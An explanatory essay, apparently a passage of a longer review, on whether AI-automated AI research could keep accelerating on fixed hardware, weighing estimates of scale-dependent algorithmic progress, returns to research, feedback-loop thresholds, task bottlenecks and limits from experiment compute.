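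Gundlach and colleagues' assumption that mixture-of-experts gives a constant twofold gain may bias the result the other way. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites one study that found a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP and another that found a twentyfold gain at 10²⁰. The estimates differ in size, but in both studies the gain grows with compute. If so, an even larger part of past progress would be scale-dependent.

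Josephson (2025) made this case before Gundlach's team, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* He reported that three changes that help at any scale gave a combined gain of 3.5x in a model with 165 million parameters, compared with 10x to 50x for the Transformer at large scale. According to Gundlach and colleagues, one of the three, FlashAttention, speeds up training without reducing the number of FLOP, so the 3.5x is not strictly a saving in compute as defined here. Josephson also describes multi-query attention, which reduces memory use. It helped the small models of 2019 only a little and became important as models grew.

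### Better data

Gundlach and colleagues used the same training data for every design and measured loss on one collection of web text. Their experiments therefore could not detect improvements in the data, which several authors think produced much of the progress.

At tenfold yearly progress, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Epoch AI argues that the two models' architectures do not seem different enough to explain a gain that large. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) attributes most of the improvement to data, and Epoch AI considers it the best argument for that view. Developers have moved from raw web text to heavily filtered and often synthetic text, aimed at the tasks they want models to do well. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars a year on data and training environments.

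In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) chose one published model recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models using combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Because loss is not comparable between models trained on different text, they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest budget, replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text gave a gain of 12.0, while replacing the model recipe gave a gain of 3.7.

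These two gains would multiply to 44-fold, but the measured joint improvement was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. As in Gundlach's ablations, combining separately measured gains overstates their joint effect. Patel and Han describe the two effects as mostly independent because a simple sum explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. The combined saving in compute can still be much smaller than the product of the two gains, because it depends on the shape of the curve that links scores to compute.

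The result may not hold for large models. Small models have limited capacity, so they benefit from careful selection of their text. Poor text does less harm to a large model, and strict filtering leaves so little text that the model has to train on it many times. Forethought cites a study in which the benefit of filtering shrinks as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. Most of the collections that Patel and Han compared were also selections from the same archive of web pages, and there is a limit to how much selection can gain from a fixed archive. They did not test synthetic data or text written by experts.

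Still, better data could plausibly bring progress without larger training runs. Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale-dependent architectures. Patel and Han, crediting Ryan Greenblatt, add that automated researchers could test many ways of selecting data by training a model on each selection and comparing the results.

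### What past progress implies for fixed compute

If a few inventions became more valuable as training runs grew, some of the progress that looked like a steady flow of new ideas came from additional compute. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress substantially. They illustrate the problem with a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that use the same method but are trained on more compute every year. The series becomes 63% more efficient each year relative to an LSTM, but it does not improve at all relative to an ordinary Transformer, over which they assume a constant twofold gain.

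Forethought compares two figures from an earlier version of Gundlach's paper. Better algorithms brought a 21,400-fold gain as compute grew, but would have brought only a 155-fold gain if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. These gains equal 14.4 and 7.3 doublings, so about half of the apparent progress needed larger training runs. Nearly all of the other half came from the one-time switch to Transformers.

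Forecasts of self-sustaining acceleration depend on the returns to research, r, which researchers often estimate by dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research inputs. If growing compute inflated the efficiency figure, the estimate of r is too high for a world in which compute stays fixed.

Some comparisons suggest that progress at a fixed scale has nevertheless been fast. Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year at a fixed, low level of performance. Part of that may come from programs that use the chips better, which saves time but not FLOP. Epoch AI compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025 and trained with the same amount of compute. The newer model does substantially better on MMLU, which implies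 a gain of 2 to 5 times a year.

Both cases show that large gains can appear without any growth in the training run itself. This is evidence against the strongest reading of Gundlach's result, that progress at fixed scale is close to zero apart from the Transformer. But neither case shows what would happen if all compute stopped growing, because researchers had more and more chips for experiments in those years, and a small model can learn from text that a larger one generated.

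Davidson published a more direct reply in November 2026. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that scale-dependent gains bias the estimates upwards, and argues that the bias is small if a laboratory compares its newest methods with those of the year before. His example uses invented numbers. A company trains its best model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025, and with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and new methods in 2026. To match the newer model, the 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP. Measured at the new scale, the gain is

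10²⁶ / (3 × 10²⁵) ≈ 3.3

which Davidson rounds to 3. For a forecast with fixed compute, the company should instead train the 2026 methods with only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain at the old scale is

(2.5 × 10²⁵) / 10²⁵ = 2.5

The reply works because a comparison over one year leaves out most of what inflated the historical figures. Both the 2025 and the 2026 methods use Transformers, so the Transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM does not affect the result. Compute also grows far less in one year than in ten. If a gain grew with compute as steeply as the Transformer's did, tripling compute would multiply the gain by 1.5, while increasing compute a thousandfold would multiply it by 15.

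The bias is still larger than it looks in Davidson's example. The calculation of r uses the number of doublings, which falls from 1.7 to 1.3 when the gain falls from 3.3 to 2.5. In that case, the estimate of r would be almost a third too high. If the year's new methods were as scale-dependent as the switch to Transformers, the gain at the old scale would be 2.2, and the estimate would be about 50% too high. Corrections of that size matter because, according to Epoch AI, estimates of r lie on both sides of the threshold for acceleration.

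Davidson's defence also applies only to figures that compare one year with the next. He guesses that rumours of tenfold yearly gains inside companies are based on such comparisons, but no company has confirmed this. Gundlach's criticism still applies to published estimates that span a decade, including the threefold one.

Forethought also suggests that past progress at fixed compute might underestimate future progress, because some methods help only above a certain scale. A laboratory whose compute stopped growing at a very high level might find that some ideas that failed in smaller runs now work. The historical record does not show how many such ideas there would be.

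Gundlach and colleagues have shown that one very important invention gained value with scale, and their evidence makes it likely that decade-long averages overstate what fixed compute allows. Their study stops before most of the work on reinforcement learning, so it does not show that the improvements since 2023 behave the same way. Davidson has shown how to keep the bias small but has not measured it. A company could measure it by training one model with its newest methods at the previous year's scale, which in his example would take a third of the compute used for the new model.

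## When AI-led research could keep accelerating on fixed hardware

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would unquestionably cause an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this does not follow. Even if AI systems did all AI research, progress would slow down if new ideas became harder to find more quickly than the AI systems became better at finding them. The case for self-sustaining acceleration on fixed hardware needs five premises, and it fails if any of them is false:

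1. Capability follows effective compute, so better software can do the work of more chips.
2. Software can keep raising effective compute on a fixed stock of chips.
3. The returns to research, r, are above one, so each doubling of research input brings more than one doubling of algorithmic efficiency.
4. A lack of compute for experiments does not hold the research back.
5. Neither the length of training runs nor a ceiling on efficiency ends the process early.

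The evidence for the first two premises is fairly good, although part of the past gain in efficiency depended on training runs getting larger. The premise about returns to research is harder to settle because the published estimates of r fall both above and below one.

### A growth law for research

Most estimates start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI, it gives the speed at which algorithmic efficiency, A, improves:

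dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

R is research input, such as the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ describes how much progress speeds up when more people work at the same time. It is usually below 1, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.5, for example, doubling the staff makes progress only 41% faster.

The exponent β describes how quickly ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, which is the proportional speed of improvement:

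growth rate = δ R^λ / A^β

With a constant staff, each doubling of efficiency divides the growth rate by 2^β. GovAI says AI researchers have already used up some easy gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and data. According to Cunningham and colleagues, industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research effort to keep growing at a steady rate.

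Automation changes the calculation because AI systems would then supply the research input themselves. On a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers of the same ability, so R rises in proportion to A. Putting this into the formula gives

growth rate ∝ A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as efficiency improves, and progress accelerates. If λ is smaller, progress slows. If they are equal, so that r = λ/β = 1, efficiency keeps doubling at regular intervals.

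This step assumes that better training methods also reduce the compute needed to run AI researchers, which is not always true. If research input grew only as A^c, with c below 1, acceleration would require the stricter condition cλ > β.

### How long each doubling takes

Suppose the first doubling of efficiency after full automation takes 12 months. By the formula, each later doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table compares λ − β = +0.2 (for example, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4) with λ − β = −0.2 (for example, λ = 0.4 and β = 0.6). With these example values, the returns to research are 1.5 and 0.67, respectively.

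| Doubling of efficiency | Months needed if λ − β = +0.2 | Months needed if λ − β = 0 | Months needed if λ − β = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Second | 10.4 | 12.0 | 13.8 |
| Third | 9.1 | 12.0 | 15.8 |
| Fourth | 7.9 | 12.0 | 18.2 |
| Fifth | 6.9 | 12.0 | 20.9 |
| Sixth | 6.0 | 12.0 | 24.0 |
| Tenth | 3.4 | 12.0 | 41.8 |
| First ten together | 70 | 120 | 242 |

With +0.2, each doubling takes less time than the last, and infinitely many fit into 7.7 years. Real efficiency can't become infinite, so the formula must fail before then. With −0.2, efficiency still rises about a thousandfold, but over 20 years rather than the six it takes with +0.2.

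The difference between the two cases is small at first. After two doublings, the accelerating process is less than four months ahead of the slowing one, so a laboratory could have trouble telling from its own records which case it was in. The difference is even smaller with the values in *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation from Epoch AI. *GATE* uses λ = 0.4 and β = 0.32 for software research, which gives an r of 1.25. Each doubling would then take about 5% less time than the last, and the doubling time would halve only after 12 or 13 doublings, when software was nearly 6,000 times as efficient.

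The starting speed matters as well. If automation cut the time for the first doubling from 12 months to one, ten doublings would take 20 months even with λ − β = −0.2. Progress could therefore still come in a large burst when AI systems first take over the work, even if r is below one and the acceleration cannot sustain itself.

### Estimating the returns from past progress

Nobody has observed fully automated AI research, so researchers estimate r from years in which people did the work. If efficiency grew at a steady rate in those years, R^λ/A^β must have stayed constant. This requires λ times the growth of research input to equal β times the growth of efficiency, and so

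r = λ/β = growth in efficiency / growth in research input

Both growth rates have to be logarithmic, which means counting doublings. If efficiency triples each year while research input doubles, r is log 3 / log 2, or about 1.6.

Several groups have applied this method or a statistical version of it. Forethought published two of the studies in 2025: Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* and Davidson and Houlden's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) studied five kinds of software in *Estimating Idea Production*. Ho and Whitfill (2025) covered three fields of AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. The ranges in the table follow different conventions, so their widths are only roughly comparable.

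| Source | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields of software | – | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | – | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

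Most of the central estimates are above one, but most of the ranges include it. The chess estimate is the lowest, and Erdil and colleagues say chess has the best data. The ranges for reinforcement learning and for linear programming, a standard optimisation method, run from below 0.5 to above 3. Only SAT solvers, which check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together, have a range entirely above one, from 1.3 to 6.9. *GATE* draws on the same study for its r of 1.25, so the choice of field can put a forecast above or below one.

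### Why the estimates differ so much

The result depends heavily on what counts as research input. Ho and Whitfill got 1.89 for language models by using the number of published papers in the field as the input. They also tried a measure based on OpenAI's staff and compute after November 2022. In their data, efficiency grew about threefold a year, while staff grew 2.3-fold and compute spending 3.7-fold. Counting only staff as input gives an r of about 1.3. If compute counts for two thirds of the input, as they estimate from its share of research spending, r is about 0.96.

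Both measures miss some of the research that contributed to progress. Papers on language models leave out ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network and owe much to computer vision research. OpenAI's inputs leave out academic research. Ho and Whitfill think that staff and compute have probably grown more slowly in academia than at the laboratories, so including academic research would raise r.

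Other errors make the estimate too high. Dividing one growth rate by the other attributes all of the progress to the measured input, including any that came from elsewhere. Erdil and colleagues warn that in chess this probably overstates the returns substantially. They found a statistically significant link between research effort and progress in chess, but consider it weak evidence because they could not correct for the possibility that progress also attracts effort. The growing size of training runs may also have inflated the efficiency figures for language models.

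The rate of efficiency growth is disputed. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guesses, rather than threefold, the estimate that counts both staff and compute would rise from 0.96 to about 2.

Even a precise estimate for the past might not carry over to automated research. Ho and Whitfill note that Jones developed the model for whole economies, in which research and productivity grow by a few per cent a year. An automated laboratory might increase its research input by several powers of ten in a few years. The formula also puts no limit on how much work can be done in parallel, so with enough researchers it predicts almost any amount of progress in five minutes. In practice, researchers must wait for experiments to finish, and some ideas depend on earlier ones. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed a version in which extra research input helps less and less when it far exceeds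 the current level of the software, but its constants are harder to estimate.

The formula also treats better AI researchers as if they were only more numerous. Unlimited copies of GPT-2 would contribute little to AI research, but a few more capable systems might contribute a great deal. Ho and Whitfill do not know whether correcting for this would raise or lower the returns. Ability could be worth far more than numbers, which would raise them, but it may also have grown much more slowly than effective compute, which would lower them.

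### Three links in a feedback loop

Cunningham and colleagues avoid counting AI researchers by asking how much each gain in capability adds to research. They describe the process with elasticities, the percentage changes that a 1% change in one quantity causes in another. Better algorithms raise capability, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Progress accelerates if a 1% gain in efficiency leads, by way of this loop, to more than enough new research to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The condition is a product of three factors:

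(returns to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1

The returns to research are the same r as before. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency triples each year and that research input does too, since staff and experiment compute have both grown at about that pace. This gives an r of 1. They use 6.5, their slope of capability against training compute, as the response of capability to efficiency. The remaining factor must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15.

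Because capability is the exponential of the ECI, meeting this threshold requires each additional ECI point to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the threshold only if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure from about a year of progress. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI in engineering work. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more. Anthropic's staff later reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. If the whole of that gain came from the 16 points, the response per point is

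ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.09

or about 9%. At the threshold, the same 16 points would have multiplied research effort by nearly 12 instead of four.

### How firm the 15% threshold is

With methods fixed, the slope is probably 2 to 4 ECI points per doubling of compute, rather than 6.5. That change alone would raise the threshold to between 17% and 35%. But a lower slope also changes the estimated rate of algorithmic progress, because the two together have to match the rise in the ECI that Epoch AI observed.

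One can check the threshold against that rise. The growth of efficiency times the slope is the number of ECI points that better software adds each year, and Cunningham's values imply about seven. The best models gained about 14 points a year, of which fivefold yearly growth in training compute would account for about 5 to 9, leaving about 5 to 9 for software. With research input still tripling each year, that puts the threshold between 12% and 23%. The threshold is uncertain, but 9% is below this entire range.

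The observed figure is less reliable than the threshold. The fourfold gain is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. It measures productivity on tasks that people do, but research also depends on compute, so total research effort must have risen by less. The survey was also about Claude Mythos Preview, whereas the gain in ECI is for Opus 4.8.

The 9% figure could instead be too low for the latest models, because it is an average over the whole period. If most of the benefit came from the last eight points, the response would be about 17% per point over that stretch, above the central threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the response to keep rising. They note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

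A second method in their paper for estimating the response also suggests that the loop was still too weak. If a laboratory divides its research budget efficiently, the response equals the share of the budget spent on running AI researchers multiplied by the value of an ECI point, measured in additional copies. Older studies of the trade-off between training and inference imply that one more point is worth as much as 15% to 30% more copies. With those values, a laboratory would have to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the threshold. Laboratories do not publish that share, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that it is still low compared with spending on staff and experiments.

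The condition describes the loop at one moment and can stop holding later, for instance if a shortage of staff, data or experiment compute weakens one of the links. The calculation also ignores improvements that make AI researchers cheaper to run without making them more capable. Cunningham and colleagues show in an appendix that such improvements form a second loop, whose strength adds to that of the first, so the two together could cross the threshold even if neither would alone. They cite a METR test in which this second loop looked weak, because AI agents trying to speed up the training of a small model made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars.

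### Tasks that AI cannot do

A feedback loop can also be strong for a while and then stall, because AI helps with some parts of research and not with others. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. Suppose that training a model takes two processes whose compute costs add up, so that

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

where A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes, and suppose that AI can improve only the second. If the two costs start out equal, making the second process ten times as efficient raises overall efficiency by a factor of 1.8. Further improvement can never raise it by more than a factor of two. Progress would then depend on the first process, which people would still have to improve by themselves. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are cheap to check, as in making inference faster, and least with the design of new architectures.

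The same problem applies to the tasks that make up research. Economists call it the Baumol effect. When some tasks become very cheap, the ones that don't improve come to make up most of the total cost and limit overall growth. Karthik Tadepalli's model for GovAI, published in October 2026, is built around this effect. It separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work that a unit of inference compute does on those tasks. The usual formula combines these two kinds of progress.

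The model combines human and AI labour into a total research input:

R = [α^(1/σ) X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

L is the number of human researchers, X is AI labour measured in equivalent human researchers, and α is the share of tasks that AI can do. The elasticity of substitution between research tasks, σ, measures how easily more work on one task can make up for less work on another. GovAI uses 0.61, a value from *GATE*, so the tasks can only partly substitute for one another. The formula holds while α is below X/(L+X). Above that point, AI labour is spread so thinly across the automated tasks that people work on them too, and R equals L + X.

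The table applies the model to a laboratory with a fixed human staff. Research input is 1 when the staff work without AI.

| AI labour, relative to human staff | Research input if AI can do 50% of tasks | If AI can do 90% | If AI can do 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.3 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 68 | 101 |
| 1,000 | 5.8 | 207 | 959 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | 366 | 134,000 |

If AI can do only half of the tasks, even unlimited AI labour raises research input less than sixfold, because people still have to do the other half. The general limit is

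R_max = L / (1−α)^(1/(1−σ))

The top row shows the opposite problem. With only ten times as much AI labour as human labour, raising the share of tasks AI can do from 90% to 99% adds nothing, because the same AI labour is spread over more tasks. A laboratory on fixed hardware therefore needs both AI that can do more tasks and software that gets more work out of each chip.

### Two returns that must both exceed one

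Each kind of progress has its own returns to research, and GovAI shows that growth eventually accelerates only if both are above one:

efficiency returns = growth in efficiency / growth in research input

capability returns = rate at which the human-only share shrinks / ((1−σ) × growth in research input)

The efficiency returns are r applied to the cost of running AI researchers. The capability returns measure how fast the limit R_max rises. A lower σ makes this condition harder to meet, because the tasks still left to humans then slow research more.

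GovAI estimates that efficiency grows by 0.92 a year and research staff by 0.86, both as logarithmic rates. These equal factors of about 2.5 and 2.4 a year. The efficiency returns are therefore

0.92 / 0.86 ≈ 1.07

Each doubling of research input makes AI researchers about 2.1 times as efficient to run, barely more than the factor of two needed to double research input again on the same hardware.

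Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so GovAI infers the capability returns from METR's time horizons. It assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length, and that the share of working hours in tasks longer than T falls as T^(−k). METR's test tasks give a k of 1.31, which means that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. Since 2023, the horizon has doubled about every 131 days, a logarithmic growth rate of 1.93 a year. Better software accounts for about 46% of that growth, according to Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's work on time horizons, and the rest came from more training compute. The human-only share therefore shrinks at a rate of

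1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93 ≈ 1.16

a year, or by a factor of about 3.2. Dividing by (1 − 0.61) × 0.86 gives capability returns of about 3.45, well above one.

### What the simulation found

GovAI then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input at random from the range that the published evidence supports.

| Outcome | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both returns above one | 49% |
| Only the capability returns above one | 37% |
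| Only the efficiency returns above one | 7% |
| Neither above one | 7% |

In 95% of simulations, the efficiency returns fell between 0.45 and 2.52, and the capability returns between 0.60 and 8.22. GovAI warns against reading 49% as the probability of self-sustaining acceleration, because the data are too poor. It puts more weight on the finding that efficiency returns were lower than capability returns in 80% of simulations. No simulation in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth had both returns above one, compared with 85% of those in the fifth with the fastest growth.

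GovAI's central estimate for efficiency depends on how it weighted its sources. It gave half the weight to the falling cost of inference and a sixth each to language-model pretraining, computer vision, and the part of past progress that did not depend on scale. Each of the first three on its own would give efficiency returns between 1.07 and 1.36. The last would give only 0.1, because it leaves out the switch to Transformers and the correction of Kaplan's rule. Excluding it would raise the combined estimate from 1.07 to about 1.26. The choice of research input matters just as much. Counting experiment compute along with staff raises input growth from 0.86 to 1.15 a year and lowers the efficiency returns to 0.8.

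The capability returns have a wider margin, but less evidence supports them. GovAI fitted k to only 15 tasks longer than four hours, and none took people more than 18.5 hours. Starting the fit at one hour instead of four lowers k to 0.52 and the capability returns to about 1.4. If research tasks also couldn't replace one another at all (σ = 0), the returns would be about 0.5. METR's tasks also differ from most real research in having clear goals and automatic scoring.

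The largest omission in GovAI's model is compute for anything other than running AI researchers, including training and experiments. A simulation can therefore count as self-sustaining acceleration even if the laboratory would lack the chips to test its ideas or train its next model. The 49% is the share of simulations in which AI labour alone could sustain the acceleration.

The model also assumes that people always keep some tasks, so it does not cover fully automated research. An AI system that chose research directions better than any person would count in the model only as more efficient at that task. Forecasters who expect a rapid acceleration often assume that AI will have this kind of superhuman judgement, and the model may underestimate its effect.

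### Why both results could be right

Cunningham and colleagues found that the loop was too weak in 2026, while both of GovAI's central estimates are above one. These results are compatible because Cunningham's calculation covers a period in which people still did much of the research, whereas GovAI's condition describes what eventually happens if capability and efficiency keep responding to research as they have in the past.

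GovAI's formula shows how the feedback could strengthen between the two stages. When AI can do half of the tasks, increasing AI labour from ten to 100 times the human staff raises research input by only 27%. When AI can do 90% of them, the same increase raises it about sixfold. A laboratory could therefore measure weak feedback for years and then see it become much stronger as AI took over the last human tasks. But if the efficiency returns turned out to be 0.8, progress would eventually slow no matter how many tasks AI could do.

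The rate of efficiency growth inside the leading laboratories would be the most helpful figure to have. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish it, along with how they divide research spending among staff, data, experiments and inference, and what share of technical advances AI produces. GovAI calculates that knowing the rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome in its model, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.

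## Whether a lack of compute for experiments would hold research back

The fourth premise of the case for self-sustaining acceleration is that a lack of compute for experiments would not hold the research back. GovAI's simulations do not show whether this is true.

Researchers need compute because theory rarely shows whether a change to a model will help. They usually have to train one model with the change and one without it, then compare the results. A million additional AI researchers would bring more ideas to test but no more compute, and running the researchers would use some of the chips that the experiments need.

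### How laboratories divide their research compute

Final training runs accounted for only about 10% of OpenAI's 2024 spending on research and development compute, but this estimate is rough. Epoch AI based the $5 billion total on press reports about documents OpenAI had shown investors in September 2024, so it includes projections for the last quarter. For GPT-4.5, the most expensive model, Epoch assumed that 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips ran for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. The middle of these ranges gives a cost of about $400 million, and the top of all three gives about $1.2 billion. Even at the higher cost, final runs would have accounted for only about a quarter of the total.

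Denain and Wu looked at whether companies behind the frontier spend a larger share on final runs, which might be expected because they can copy methods that the leaders have already tested. MiniMax's 22.6% fits this pattern, but Z.ai's 12.3% is close to OpenAI's share. Copying may save some experiments, but Epoch AI points out that MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final runs.

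The most detailed account covers Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) counted 8.34 million GPU-hours of training, of which 82.2% went into development, including failed runs. Development's share was 68.5% in pretraining, more than 90% in reinforcement learning and 97.5% in the stage where the developers tried out mixtures of curated data. For an earlier set of models, trained mostly by pretraining, development took about half of the compute. Each new stage of training brings its own settings to test. *Olmo 3* (2025), the models' technical report, adds that theory gives less guidance for post-training, especially for reinforcement learning, so the developers had to find good settings by experiment.

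Final runs took an even smaller share of the compute, less than 4%, in the development of the speech model Moshi, according to *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026). Designing and tuning the model took 71%, and debugging and failed runs took almost 14%.

These figures show that research uses a great deal of compute, but not how much it needs. Extra researchers could do little without more chips if most of the experiments were necessary, but better researchers could learn the same things with less compute if many of the experiments were failed runs or poor choices. The division of compute may also be changing quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

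### A ceiling on the speed of progress

Economists often use a simple formula to describe how far one input can replace another. Applied to AI research, it is

Y = (aL^ρ + (1−a)K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is the speed of algorithmic progress, L is research labour and K is experiment compute, all measured relative to their present levels. The weight a gives the present importance of labour, and ρ determines how easily labour and compute replace each other. The elasticity of substitution follows from ρ:

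σ = 1/(1−ρ)

When ρ is positive, σ is above 1 and the inputs are substitutes, so enough labour can make up for a lack of compute. When ρ is negative, σ is below 1 and they are complements. In that case L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and with compute fixed at K = 1 the speed can never exceed

Y_max = (1−a)^(1/ρ)

The table gives the speed of progress for an a of 0.5.

| ρ | σ | Speed with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With 100,000 times | With unlimited labour |
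|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | No ceiling |

With ten times the labour, the speed is between 1.8 and 3.2 in every row, so we would learn little about the ceiling from the early effects of automation.

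The ceiling depends as much on a, the weight on labour, as on ρ. Ho and Whitfill estimated that compute accounts for about two thirds of research spending, which suggests that a is about one third. At a ρ of −0.2, that lowers the ceiling from 32 to 7.6. If a were two thirds instead, the ceiling would be 243.

A ceiling on research input also changes the condition for acceleration, because ideas keep getting harder to find while the input stops growing. If σ is below 1, progress on fixed compute must eventually slow down, unless new ideas become easier to find as software improves. Returns to research, r, above 1 are enough for acceleration only if σ is above 1. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's weight, a, must exceed 1, so r must be above 3 when a is one third. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* also multiplies by labour's weight in its estimate based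 on OpenAI's staff and compute, which cuts the effective returns to about a third and leaves them well below 1.

### Evidence from other industries

Most measurements of σ come from industries where labour works with machinery. A 2014 estimate for US manufacturing was 0.7, which makes ρ about −0.4 and limits research to about six times its present speed. Researchers at Epoch AI argued that a bottleneck this strong would end an acceleration before software became ten times as efficient.

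Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that such estimates are a poor guide to AI research. They typically use data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, whereas automation could raise research labour by many powers of ten. They also measure the effect of adding workers, but not of making them more capable or faster. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a laboratory were as good as its best researcher rather than its median one. Longer-run estimates of σ tend to be closer to 1, perhaps because firms gradually find methods that make better use of the plentiful input. Fast AI researchers might find such methods in days or weeks.

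Davidson also finds the implied ceilings implausibly low. He thinks unlimited superintelligent researchers could speed up progress more than tenfold, even with today's chips, which would rule out a ρ below −0.3 in his version of the formula. He prefers a range of −0.2 to 0.

The doubts about extrapolation are sound, but they also apply to his range, which rests on his own reasoning and on conversations with researchers about what abundant labour could do. He accepts that a sceptic could maintain that the ceiling is low. He cautiously gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

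### What four laboratories' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ for AI research itself. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Their method is to see how the laboratories responded to prices. When compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, a laboratory that wants to keep its costs down will buy more compute per researcher. The easier it is to replace researchers with compute, the larger this shift will be:

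ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/p) + constant

Here w is the wage and p is the price of compute, so the slope of the fitted line is σ. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. By this estimate, labour and compute are strong substitutes, and a shortage of chips would not prevent an acceleration.

They then changed one assumption. As the largest models grow, an experiment may also have to grow to be informative about them. What researchers need would then be a number of near-frontier experiments, E, instead of a quantity of raw compute:

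E = xK/T

T is the compute of the laboratory's training runs, and x is how many times smaller an experiment can be and still teach researchers what they need. If experiments a thousandth of the size are enough, x is 1,000. With E in place of K, the estimate of σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The formula does not allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, additional researchers contribute nothing without additional experiments.

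An example with invented numbers shows why the answer reverses. Suppose the price of compute halves relative to wages, while compute per researcher and the size of training runs both grow eightfold. If the input is raw compute, its use per researcher rose eightfold as its price halved, so σ is ln 8 / ln 2, or 3. If the input is experiments, each one now takes eight times the compute at half the price, so it costs four times as much relative to wages. Each researcher still runs the same number of experiments despite the higher price, so σ is 0.

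The same spending could therefore mean that laboratories replaced people with cheap compute, or that they kept paying for increasingly expensive experiments because they couldn't do without them. Whitfill and Wu have better data for the estimate based on raw compute. But if that estimate were correct, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed σ, and σ changed completely.

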